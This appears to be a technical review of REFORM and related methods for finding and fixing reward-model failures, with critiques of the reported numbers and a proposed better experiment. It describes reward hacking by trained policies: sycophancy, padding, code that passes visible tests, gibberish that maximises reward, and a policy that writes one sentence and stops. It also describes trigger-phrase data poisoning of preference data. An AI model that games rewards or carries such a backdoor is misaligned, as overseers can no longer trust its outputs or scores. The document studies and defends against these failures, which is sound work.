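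Subtracting the base rate from the total gives only a rough correction. A search is likely to succeed on pairs that the reward model already ordered wrongly, so it is better to report those pairs separately. Suppose the search succeeds on 70% of the BeaverTails examples, or 358 of 512. If that includes all 160 pairs that were already wrong, it succeeded on 198 of the 352 pairs that the reward model had ordered correctly, or 56%.

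The size of REFORM's enlarged training set is hard to reconcile with the detection results. Pathmanathan and Huang searched from 5% of the Anthropic training pairs, about 2,127, looking for one false negative and one false positive per pair. They report that the training set grew by 4,253 pairs, from 42,537 to 46,790, which is almost exactly two new pairs for each pair searched. The BeaverTails set grew by the same proportion.

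If the researchers discarded every response that didn't flip, as they describe, then nearly every search must have succeeded. That would be surprising, since they acknowledge incomplete coverage for false positives and the searched pairs had the widest reward gaps to overcome. They may have listed the sizes before discarding anything, or repeated failed searches until they worked. The paper doesn't explain the sizes, so they aren't good evidence of a near-perfect success rate.

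### Missing controls

Neither the later preprint nor the workshop version compares the search with ordinary responses from the same aligned policy, so readers cannot tell how much the reward guidance contributes. On the bank prompt, for example, a policy that tends to refuse might, without guidance, write a clean refusal that the reward model scores below 2.08.

Other results in the paper suggest that such failures may be common. For a later experiment, Pathmanathan and Huang sampled pairs of responses from a policy without any search and scored them with the original reward model. A clear, well-spelt refusal to help someone manipulate public records scored −11.81, a factual description of crack cocaine scored −19.63, and sensible advice to an environmental regulator about offers of favours scored −11.19. All three scores are well below −3.56, the lowest reward in the printed Mistral search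 results.

These are not confirmed false negatives, because the paper doesn't report a reward for a worse response to the same prompt, and reward levels can't be compared directly across prompts. The responses also stop mid-sentence, which may have lowered their scores. Pathmanathan and Huang picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how common such scores are. But they suggest that some of the reward model's mistakes appear in ordinary text, where simple sampling would find them.

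The experiment also has no comparison search that picks tokens at random from the top-K set. If the reward model gives untidy text lower scores in general, a refusal garbled by random choices may flip as well. Reward guidance would then have found nothing that random choices wouldn't.

### A better test

A stronger experiment would generate responses to the same prompts in four ways, each forming one arm of the test:

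- **Unsteered:** one ordinary sample from the aligned policy.
- **Random top-K:** the search runs as usual, but at each step it shuffles the five partial scores among the five candidates before choosing. The search then departs from the policy about as often and as far as before, but the scores no longer carry information about the tokens.
- **Reward-minimising:** the search with the real partial scores.
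- **Lowest-of-n:** the response with the lowest reward out of n ordinary samples.

A search with five candidates takes as much compute as sampling and scoring three responses, according to the earlier estimate for two 7B models, so lowest-of-n gets n = 3. The random top-K arm takes the same compute as the search because it computes the same partial scores. The unsteered arm can use the first of the three samples, so it needs no extra compute.

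Before the test, the developer fixes K and α using other prompts. All four arms use the same new prompts, and the reward model scores every finished response. Human raters see each response next to the non-preferred response to the same prompt, in random order. They don't know the rewards, the arm or which response came from the dataset. They judge separately which response is less harmful and which is better overall. Two raters check each pair, and a response keeps its class only if both clearly prefer it to the non-preferred one.

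The most important result is the joint rate, the share of prompts where the raters prefer the found response but the reward model scores it lower. The following numbers for 300 prompts are invented and use one of the two rating standards.

| Arm | Flips | Class kept | Both | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 102 | 288 | 93 | 31% |
| Random top-K | 138 | 264 | 111 | 37% |
| Reward-minimising | 216 | 234 | 156 | 52% |
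| Lowest-of-3 | 156 | 282 | 141 | 47% |

The search flips 72% of prompts, compared with 34% for unsteered samples, but the joint rate rises by much less, from 31% to 52%. The random top-K arm reaches a joint rate of 37% without using the reward, so random choices account for 6 points of the 21-percentage-point gain. The information in the partial scores accounts for the other 15.

Lowest-of-3 finds almost as many true failures as the search, and about 90% of its flips are real failures, compared with 72% for the search. Treating every flip as a failure would mislabel 60 of the search's responses but only 15 of those from lowest-of-3.

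Splitting the prompts by whether the reward model originally ordered the labelled pair correctly shows where the search helps. Suppose the reward model ordered 100 of the 300 pairs wrongly. On those prompts, the unsteered arm finds 63 true failures and the search finds 72. On the other 200, the unsteered arm finds 30 and the search finds 84. In this example, 54 of the 63 additional failures come from prompts whose pairs the reward model had ordered correctly.

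The test results should also include the uncertainty in the differences. Suppose that only the search succeeded on 50 prompts and only lowest-of-3 succeeded on 35. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1 to 11, so the two methods could be equally good. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 900 prompts.

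With 300 prompts, the four arms produce at most 1,200 responses. If each check takes a minute, having two raters check every response would take 40 hours in total. Measuring only the joint rate requires checking just the 612 flips, which would roughly halve the work, but the developer should mix in some responses that didn't flip so that the raters can't assume every response is a suspected failure. A language model could do more of the checks once its answers had matched the human ones on a sample from every arm. That sample needs to include garbled responses, since a judge that is reliable on clean text may not be reliable on those.

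For false positives, the same test uses the flipped policy, a reward-maximising search and the highest-scoring of three samples. Raters then compare each found response with the preferred one. The found response counts as a failure only if they clearly judge it worse.

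## Other ways to search for reward-model failures

In REFORM, people or other models judge the class of each response after the search. Several other methods try to determine the class beforehand, for instance by starting from a wrong answer. Most of them search for bad responses with high rewards, because it is often easier to establish that a response is bad than that it is good.

### Rewriting along named attributes

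In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) introduced the attribute-based rewriting that REFORM uses as a baseline. They wanted to explain a reward model's preferences rather than collect its mistakes. A contrastive explanation shows which changes to a response would reverse a preference and which would not.

The method starts from a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites the response around them, making the higher-scoring response of a pair worse or the lower-scoring one better. The reward model then scores the new version against the other original response. If the preference flips, the attribute influenced the reward model's scores.

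This gives readable reasons for a model's preference. In one example, two reward models preferred a response that avoids giving private information about a phone number. One model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate in tone or changed how assertive it was. The other model, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, changed its preference only for the rewrites about sensitive information and informativeness, so its preference depended more on privacy.

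The method found a flip for both responses in 69% of pairs from the harmlessness data and 80% of pairs from the helpfulness data, compared with 22% and 21% for random rewriting. But each response got 15 rewrites, and only one had to produce a flip. The method found a flip for 85% of the lower-scoring responses in the harmlessness data, a rate that 15 independent rewrites would reach if each had a 12% chance of success. These rates are therefore not comparable with REFORM's, which come from one response per prompt.

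The rewrites change quality on purpose, so a flip alone doesn't show a failure. Jiang and colleagues leave labelling the new pairs to future work, but they report one case where the label is clear. GPT-4o often made a response less appropriate by inserting "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?" They collected 110 of these rude versions and compared each with its original.

| Reward model | Rude version preferred |
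|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 75% |
| DeBERTa, two versions, 0.4 billion | 51% and 56% |
| Two Llama-based models, 8 billion | 30% and 15% |

The two texts differ only in the insult, so almost no one would dispute which is worse. Jiang and colleagues noticed the problem while reading examples. Being able to find problems this way is the main advantage of a method with readable output.

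Its main weakness is that the list contains only attributes that came from a language model or an earlier dataset. Jiang and colleagues built it partly by asking GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in their test pairs, so a developer doesn't have to guess every attribute alone. But the list has no entry for stray capitals or for refusals in Chinese, both of which REFORM found without anyone naming them first.

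#### Edits that should never help

Another approach is to edit responses only in ways that should not improve them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) swaps words in rejected responses and injects sentences into chosen ones. It counts a failure whenever the edited text scores higher than the original.

This largely removes the need for a class check, although a swapped word could occasionally improve a bad response. The failures are weaker than REFORM's, because a rise of 0.01 in reward counts even if the edited response still scores far below the preferred one.

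The same work shows that the result depends on search effort. One trained model looked fairly robust under the standard search but much less robust when the search tried more variants. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the reward model is good or that the search was weak.

### Training an adversary against two reward models

GPT-4o's rewrites don't improve with practice. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning does, because each success makes similar responses more likely. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such an adversary, called Adv-RM, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It earns

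r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here r₁ is the reward model under test, r₂ is a second reward model, and T(x) is the average r₁ of ordinary responses to the same prompt. When a response's r₁ is below T(x), the adversary's reward is r₁ minus a constant, which is always less than it could get above T(x). The rewards are on a standardised scale, and Bukharin and colleagues tried λ at 8, 10 and 12.

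With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the tested model and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 1 + 30 = 31, while one that scores 3 and 0 gets only 3. The adversary therefore gains little by maximizing the tested model's score. It searches for text that the second model rates as terrible and the tested model rates as better than average.

After training, Adv-RM keeps only responses whose value of r₁ − λ · r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. It treats these as bad without asking anyone to judge them.

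#### Whether disagreement means low quality

Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a third, larger reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. For ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. For the adversary's responses, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is good evidence of low quality only when it is very large.

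The heavy weight on the second model helps explain this. The adversary minimises that model's reward, so it tends to write text that is actually bad, which is useful here but a problem for REFORM's search.

In the experiment with the gold model, an attack counted as a strict success if the tested model scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. A policy trained only on the tested model's reward succeeded on 1.3%, even though it was trained for three times as long as was useful. It often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. So even after heavy optimisation, high reward alone is poor evidence that a response is bad.

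Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the tested model scored the adversary's response higher than the other response in the pair, but the judge rated the other response higher.

| Reward model under test | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
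| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four people rated 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The language-model judges compared each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

The 24% is a reason for caution about automatic class checks, because human raters confirmed more than three times as many attacks on the same reward model as Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text may fool the judges too. Llama 405B also comes from the same family as the 70B reward model, so they may share weaknesses, though the experiment doesn't test that.

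Each reward model had its own weakness. One overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another didn't penalize nonsense inside long text, and the largest gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a developer can't rely on failures collected from someone else's reward model.

Adv-RM misses any error that both reward models make. This is a serious gap when they are trained on the same preference data, since both will then reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The method can also flag a correct score from the tested model as an error, when the second model gives a good response a low score. Human raters didn't confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, and some of those may be false alarms of this kind.

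Training one adversary took 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. An adversary learns the weaknesses of one reward model, so a developer has to train it again for the next. REFORM's search requires training only the policy that proposes tokens, and a developer can reuse that policy for several reward models with the same vocabulary.

### Looking inside the reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a classifier. A language model called the Hacker learns to write high-reward responses. A small network called the Auditor learns to recognise which of them exploit a flaw in the reward model, using that model's internal activations (the numbers from which it computes its final score). The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor classifies its response as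 genuine, so the two improve against each other.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine responses, Beigi and colleagues use preferred responses from the dataset, checked against a measure of success for the task. To choose the exploits, they give each of the Hacker's responses a score

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures excess reward as the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the rewards of the two labelled responses. If the preferred response gets 2, the other labelled response gets 1 and the Hacker's response gets 4, then G = (4 − 2) / 1 = 2. G is zero if the Hacker's response doesn't outscore the preferred one, so it is positive exactly when the inequality for a false positive holds.

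C provides the evidence about class. It is the cosine of the angle between two directions in activation space, one from the non-preferred response to the preferred response and the other from the non-preferred response to the Hacker's. C is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. With G = 2, a response with C = 0.9 gets S = 0.2, and one with C = 0.1 gets S = 1.8. The second response gained its reward in a way that has little to do with why people liked the preferred response, so it is more likely to be an exploit.

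#### How well the Auditor works

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and writing code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. The Auditor averaged 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

They also compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with high rewards.

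| Measure | Genuine | Exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4's rating of the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor's rating | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The activations evidently contain information about quality that the final score loses. But most of the Auditor's success doesn't come from the direction C. The AUC was 0.78 with G alone, and 0.74 with no selection, which means treating every response from the Hacker as an exploit. The Hacker optimises so hard for reward that most of its high-scoring responses are exploits, and Beigi and colleagues report a verified exploit yield of 0.71.

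The Auditor isn't independent of the reward model under test, because it reads that model's activations. Beigi and colleagues partly address this weakness by verifying exploits with separate task measures. They also built a test set in which genuine responses pointed away from the preferred direction and exploits pointed towards it, and the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. But they acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by errors in the preference data. For example, if annotators rewarded flattery, the direction from worse to better responses would partly point towards flattery.

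An Auditor also generalises only to similar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected padding well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When only one of the training and test tasks was code, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, so it can't be used on a model that a developer can reach only through an online service.

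### Dropping the requirement for natural text

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) looked for high-scoring text without requiring it to be language. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the tested reward model's scores alone, while a fixed token substitution turned its output into nonsense. The method needs no gradients, activations or second reward model.

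They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The attack had two versions, which differ in how they substitute tokens. It produced eight responses for each of 100 prompts, and they compared these with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

| Text scored | Llama version: average reward | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen version: average reward | Beats GPT-5 |
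|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised nonsense, version A | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised nonsense, version B | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the class of these responses as self-evident, and it is hard to disagree. The printed examples are strings of fragments from several languages mixed with pieces of computer code. When the prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, nobody could reasonably rank such a string above a story. These examples therefore avoid the disputes over REFORM's examples, such as whether to judge responses by harmlessness or by overall quality.

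The reward models give high scores to particular patterns that the training found, not to strange text in general. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and so did the nonsense that the attack produced before training, which averaged −18.15 for version B on the Llama model.

A token-by-token search would probably have missed at least some of these patterns. Zhang and colleagues cut the version A responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the partial responses with the Llama model. The shortest had negative rewards, and the average reward was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens but above 30 at the full 2,048. The low partial scores would have done little to guide a search toward these responses. Reinforcement learning could find them because it used only the scores of finished responses.

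The attack shows how wrong the scores can be in the worst case, which matters most when outsiders can submit text to a filter or a ranking system. The results don't mean that a policy in ordinary training would start to write gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and the token substitution forced the text out of normal language from the start.

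### Starting from a wrong solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, instead of giving one reward to the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how much adding optimised text can raise the scores of solutions with flawed reasoning. The added text doesn't repair the reasoning, so the solution is still flawed and nobody has to judge it again.

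The reward model gives solutions rewards from 0 to 1. The optimiser used the model's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens that would raise the average reward of eight flawed solutions from one year's AIME competition. Tiwari and colleagues then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the next year's AIME.

| Process reward model | New solutions, unchanged | With 100 optimised tokens |
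|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model scored wrong solutions close to the maximum, while the larger one's scores barely changed and the Qwen model's fell. One likely reason is that the models combine step scores differently. Skywork uses the score of the last step as the reward for the whole solution, so inflating that one score is enough to get a high reward. Qwen uses the lowest score of any step, so a high reward requires every step to score well. With only eight solutions in each set, the differences between the two larger models and their baselines could easily be noise.

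#### A model that resists one search can fail another

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. The problems have known answers, so they used accuracy as the class check.

With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. To find out what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy averaged 0.246. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

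The Qwen model, which had resisted the optimised tokens, did worse here. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model that looks only for wrong steps has nothing to penalise. The high score is clearly a false positive if it is meant to measure how useful an answer is, but not if it is only a check for errors.

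### Why maximising and minimising differ

Almost no string of tokens is a good answer to a given prompt. A search for false positives, which are bad responses with high rewards, can therefore find bad responses easily if it stays away from sensible text, but it has difficulty reaching a high reward. When searching for false negatives, the hard part is finding a good response with a low reward, since low rewards are common.

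On the Llama reward model, none of the random tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored above GPT-5's answer. Someone who counted every low-scoring response as a false negative could report a 100% success rate without any search, even though the reward model would have judged every one of those responses correctly.

Naturalness therefore matters more when minimising the reward. It keeps either kind of search relevant to text that the reward model will score in practice, and in a search for false negatives it also keeps good responses good.

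This also makes it harder to use the trained adversaries to search for false negatives. Suppose Adv-RM rewarded the adversary for responses that the tested model scores low and the second model scores high. With a weight of 10 on the second model, the adversary would mostly maximise that model's reward, and it might do so with nonsense of the kind Zhang and colleagues report. The tested model's low score would then be correct and the second model's high score wrong. Adv-RM works as published because responses optimised for a low reward are usually bad, and those optimised for a high reward are often bad too.

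Like REFORM, the adversaries would need a limit on how far they can move from an ordinary, well-behaved policy. Meaning-preserving edits are a simpler way to find false negatives, since a paraphrase of a good answer is normally still good. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions, the scores from the two larger process reward models changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But a paraphrase stays close to one existing response, so it can't reveal a bias against a kind of answer that the dataset doesn't contain, such as a refusal where both labelled responses comply.

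| Purpose | Suitable search | What it needs | What settles the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find good responses with low rewards | Reward-guided decoding from an aligned policy | Token probabilities and reward scores | Raters who compare each find with the non-preferred response |
| Find errors on text a policy often writes | Lowest or highest reward among n ordinary samples | Finished responses and reward scores | Raters, as above |
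| Explain a preference in words | Rewriting along named attributes | A list of attributes and a strong language model | Raters, unless the edit is plainly harmful, such as an insult |
| Find bad responses that a trained policy might exploit | Adversary against two reward models | A second reward model with different errors, and a training run | The second model's very low score, then raters |
| Recognise exploits as they appear in training | Hacker and Auditor | The reward model's activations and labelled pairs | Excess reward and its direction, checked with task measures |
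| Measure the worst case for a public filter or ranking | Optimised nonsense | Reward scores and a training run | A glance at the text |
| Test a model that scores mathematical steps | Optimised text added to flawed solutions, then a training run | Gradients, and problems with known answers | The solution was wrong from the start |

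## Retraining the reward model on the failures found

REFORM turns each failure into a new training pair in the right order and then trains the reward model again. Pathmanathan and Huang do this in four steps:

1. They compute the Bradley–Terry loss of every training pair under the original reward model and take the 5% with the lowest loss. These are the pairs that the model orders correctly by the widest margins.
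2. From each of these prompts, they search for a good response with a low reward, y₊′, and a bad one with a high reward, y₋′.
3. They keep y₊′ only if it scores below the non-preferred response y₋, and y₋′ only if it scores above the preferred response y₊.
4. They add the pairs (y₊′, y₋) and (y₊, y₋′) to the original data, with the first response of each pair labelled as preferred, and train a new reward model from scratch.

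The refusal to help attack a bank would be paired with the response that suggests ways to do it, with the refusal marked as preferred. The original rewards are −1.21 for the refusal and 2.08 for the other response, which gives this preference a probability of only 4%. The new pair therefore has a loss of 3.33, compared with 0.26 for the labelled pair.

### Starting from low-loss pairs

Pathmanathan and Huang justify the first step with earlier evidence that low-loss pairs strongly influence training. The evidence comes from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which examines attacks that swap the labels on some of the training data. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response, and the attackers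 swapped the labels of the pairs with the widest gaps in implied reward, which also have the lowest loss.

The attack worked well when the attackers also added a trigger phrase to the prompts of the swapped pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the trained policy's responses to prompts with the trigger on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through data with 0.5% of the pairs swapped, a Llama 2 policy averaged 3.42 if the attackers had chosen the pairs by score and 2.26 if they had chosen at random. Attackers choosing at random had to swap about 4% of the pairs to reach the higher average.

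This only weakly supports REFORM's choice. Without a trigger, which is closer to REFORM's situation, swapping 25% of the pairs by score did as much harm as swapping 50% at random, so the advantage shrank to about a factor of two. Pathmanathan and colleagues also note that earlier work on PPO, which does train a separate reward model, had found no benefit from choosing the pairs with the widest reward gaps.

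The mechanism doesn't carry over to REFORM either. If a pair has a reward gap of 4, training weights its correction to the model by 0.02 when the label is right and by 0.98 when it is swapped, so swapping gives a large effect to a pair that had almost none. REFORM leaves the original label alone and adds a new pair. Step 3 guarantees that the original reward model gets the new pair wrong, so the new pair's weight under that model is above 0.5 whichever pair the search started from.

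A better argument for choosing low-loss pairs is that their labels are more likely to be right, because the reward model and the annotator agree by a wide margin. The label matters because each new pair uses one of the two labelled responses as its point of comparison. But a wide margin also means that a false negative must score very low to count, and responses that score very low more often deserve it. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report a run that starts from randomly chosen pairs, which would show whether the selection helps.

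A developer also has to repeat the selection for each new model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either.

### Wrong labels among the new pairs

Step 3 compares rewards but doesn't check the class of the response, so a harmful answer that deserved its low score passes the filter. REFORM then adds it to the training data as a *preferred* response.

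In the earlier invented example, 80% of responses kept their class and 70% flipped, so between 20% and 29% of the flips were bad responses that deserved their low scores. Applied to the roughly 2,127 false-negative searches on the Anthropic data, those rates would give about 1,490 new pairs, of which 300 to 425 might have the wrong label. This is under 1% of the training set and probably wouldn't harm the reward model much overall. It could do more harm on harmful requests that the original model handled well, because most of the wrong labels would be on those.

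Pathmanathan and Huang used the responses without human labels to save money, but suggest a round of human annotation as an improvement. If two raters each spent one minute on every variant, checking all 4,254 would take about 140 hours of their combined time.

### The reported dataset sizes

| Training pairs | Original | REFORM | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 |

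The growth of about two new pairs for each pair searched is hard to reconcile with a filter that discards some of them. Both REFORM sizes are also exactly 1.1 times the original, rounded down, and the Anthropic set grew by an odd number of pairs, even though generating two variants per selected pair always gives an even number. The sizes therefore seem to have been calculated rather than counted from the pairs that passed the filter. If 70% of the new pairs had passed, the Anthropic set would have about 45,500 pairs. The paper's text doesn't resolve this, because it describes the addition as 5% and gives BeaverTails 75,077 original pairs.

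The baseline in the last column is RRM, short for robust reward model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed it to stop reward models from relying on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length or bold type. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a model can get 80% of pairs right by counting tokens. RRM therefore adds training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. In these pairs, an on-topic response is labelled better than an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses are labelled a tie.

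For each prompt, the method adds the responses from two other examples, which makes six responses and 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight pair an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six are ties between off-topic responses. Most of the 14 extra pairs are too easy to teach the model anything, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Their training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

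The RRM datasets in the REFORM comparison are exactly eight times the size of the originals, which corresponds to each original pair plus half of its 14 extra pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang either skipped the second filter or listed the sizes before applying it. With the filter, RRM would probably need far fewer pairs, so the table overstates REFORM's data advantage.

REFORM also needs much more computation per new pair, because RRM only reshuffles existing text. By the earlier estimate, REFORM's published code passes about 910,000 tokens through the reward model for one 512-token search, or 3.9 billion for 4,254 searches. Training once on the 297,759 extra RRM pairs would take as much computation as scoring about 1.1 billion tokens, assuming responses of the same length and a training step that takes three times as much computation as scoring. If REFORM stored and reused its calculations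 during each search, all 4,254 searches would need only about 11 million tokens, far less computation than training on the extra RRM pairs.

### Robustness to four kinds of rewriting

To test whether the new reward model is more robust, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B rewrite preferred responses from the test set in four ways: lengthening the text, capitalising harmful words, repeating them or misspelling them. They then measured the percentage by which the win rate fell when the rewritten responses replaced the originals. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher than the non-preferred one.

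The abstract of the ACL version claims an average improvement of 35% to 45% across both datasets and the Mistral and Qwen models. The later preprint adds that REFORM was more robust than RRM on average. Neither that preprint nor the workshop version gives the values behind its bar charts or explains what the percentage is relative to, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose rewriting cuts the original model's win rate from 63% to 38%, a relative drop of 40%, and cuts REFORM's from 63% to about 48%, a relative drop of 24%. That is a 40% improvement if measured by the size of the drop, but REFORM still wins less than half the time on rewritten responses.

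Capitalisation was the exception, with a "slight drop" according to the captions. This is surprising because stray capitals are the most obvious feature of the failures the search found. One possible reason is that a language model splits "CybeaR AttaCK" and "CYBERATTACK" into different tokens, so learning to handle one may not help with the other.

There is also no result for the most direct test, running the same search on the retrained reward model with new prompts. The search should find fewer confirmed failures if retraining fixed the weakness, but it might find as many as before, with different features, if retraining only replaced that weakness with another.

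### Rewards that overshoot

The paper gives one example each for verbosity, capitals and repetition, with the rewards before and after retraining. The second reward column is labeled "Rejected Reward", but its values are apparently REFORM's.

| Rewrite | Reward model | Clean preferred response | Rewritten preferred response | Non-preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Original | 4.63 | −15.44 | 4.50 |
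| Verbosity | REFORM | 3.81 | 4.53 | 2.44 |
| Capitals | Original | 1.71 | −0.34 | 1.45 |
| Capitals | REFORM | 2.09 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Repetition | Original | 3.28 | −8.38 | 2.08 |
| Repetition | REFORM | 3.39 | 8.75 | 2.84 |

A rewritten response that is clumsier than the clean one but still better than the non-preferred one should score between the two. After retraining, none of the three rewritten responses does. The capitalised response still scores below the non-preferred one, although the gap shrank from 1.80 to 0.45. The verbose and repetitive responses now score above the clean ones.

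The repetitive response, the most extreme, explains how to attack a bank and says most things several times, for instance "malware, more malware, and even advanced malware". Its reward is 5.36 points higher than the clean version's, about ten times the gap between the two labelled responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this predicts that people would prefer the repetitive version more than 99% of the time. Since the content is harmful, the original score of −8.38 may have been more accurate for a reward model that is supposed to measure harmlessness.

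The verbose example is also flawed because Llama rewrote the prompt along with the response and merged them into one very long sentence, which begins as a question about the burka and is left unfinished. This response doesn't seem clearly preferable, so the original model's low score may have been partly right here too.

The robustness measure counts the verbose and repetitive examples as complete successes. It rewrites only the preferred response and checks only whether that response still beats the non-preferred one, so it never treats a high score as a failure. A reward model that strongly favored repetition would get a perfect result on the repetition test. To detect such a preference, a developer should also rewrite the non-preferred response and check that it still loses to the original preferred one, and compare each original preferred response with its rewritten version.

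#### Why the new pairs allow it

Each pair built from a false negative teaches the reward model to score an odd-looking good response above an ordinary non-preferred one, but puts no upper limit on the odd response's reward. Each pair built from a false positive teaches it to score an ordinary preferred response above an odd-looking bad one. If there are equally many pairs of each kind and the responses are odd in the same ways, the oddness roughly cancels out and only the content can explain the labels. But the search did not fully cover false positives, and if fewer of those pairs passed the filter, the training data would favour odd text overall.

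It is safer to correct the new response's spelling and capitals and add a pair in which the corrected version beats the garbled one than to add a pair in which the original preferred response beats the new one. In the bank case, the original preferred response helps the attacker and the new one refuses, so the second kind of pair would train the reward model to prefer helping the attacker. The first kind, together with REFORM's own pair, correctly ranks the clean refusal above the garbled refusal, and both above help with the attack.

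Another option is to penalise differences in either direction, as Wu and colleagues do for paraphrases with an extra term in the training loss. Such a term would penalise a repetitive version equally for scoring 5 points too high or 5 points too low. Training on paraphrases alone also made their models more robust to other kinds of changes. Policy outputs improved using these models won up to 59% of comparisons against those improved using a standard reward model.

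*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's weights directly instead of retraining it. A scalar reward model computes its score by multiplying each internal activation in a list h by the matching weight in a list w and adding up the results. *HARVE* compares good responses with exploits that have the same content, finds the directions in activation space that separate them, and removes the part of w that lies along those directions. If d is one of them, the new weights satisfy w · d = 0, so a change in h along d doesn't affect the reward. The edit therefore can't overcorrect by reversing the model's preference along d, though it could remove the effect of a feature that legitimately matters. The paper reports better robustness than with fine-tuning across eight reward models, without a loss of general ability.

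### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

On 512 unmodified test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell slightly.

| | Original | REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

These differences are three pairs in the Anthropic data and about nine in BeaverTails. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so neither fall is clear evidence of harm, but harm is still possible. If the two BeaverTails models disagreed on 60 of the 512 pairs, the difference would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the true loss could be anything from zero to nearly 5 points.

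On BeaverTails, Pathmanathan and Huang also tried continuing to train the original reward model on the new pairs alone, which takes less compute. Accuracy fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's last hidden layer raised it only to 52.32%.

The original model got every new pair wrong, so the quickest way to fit them in fine-tuning is to reverse many of its rankings. The fine-tuning data includes none of the ordinary cases it used to get right. When the model trains from scratch on everything, at least ten of every eleven pairs are original ones. A developer might get a similar result with less compute by mixing original pairs into the fine-tuning data, but the paper doesn't test this.

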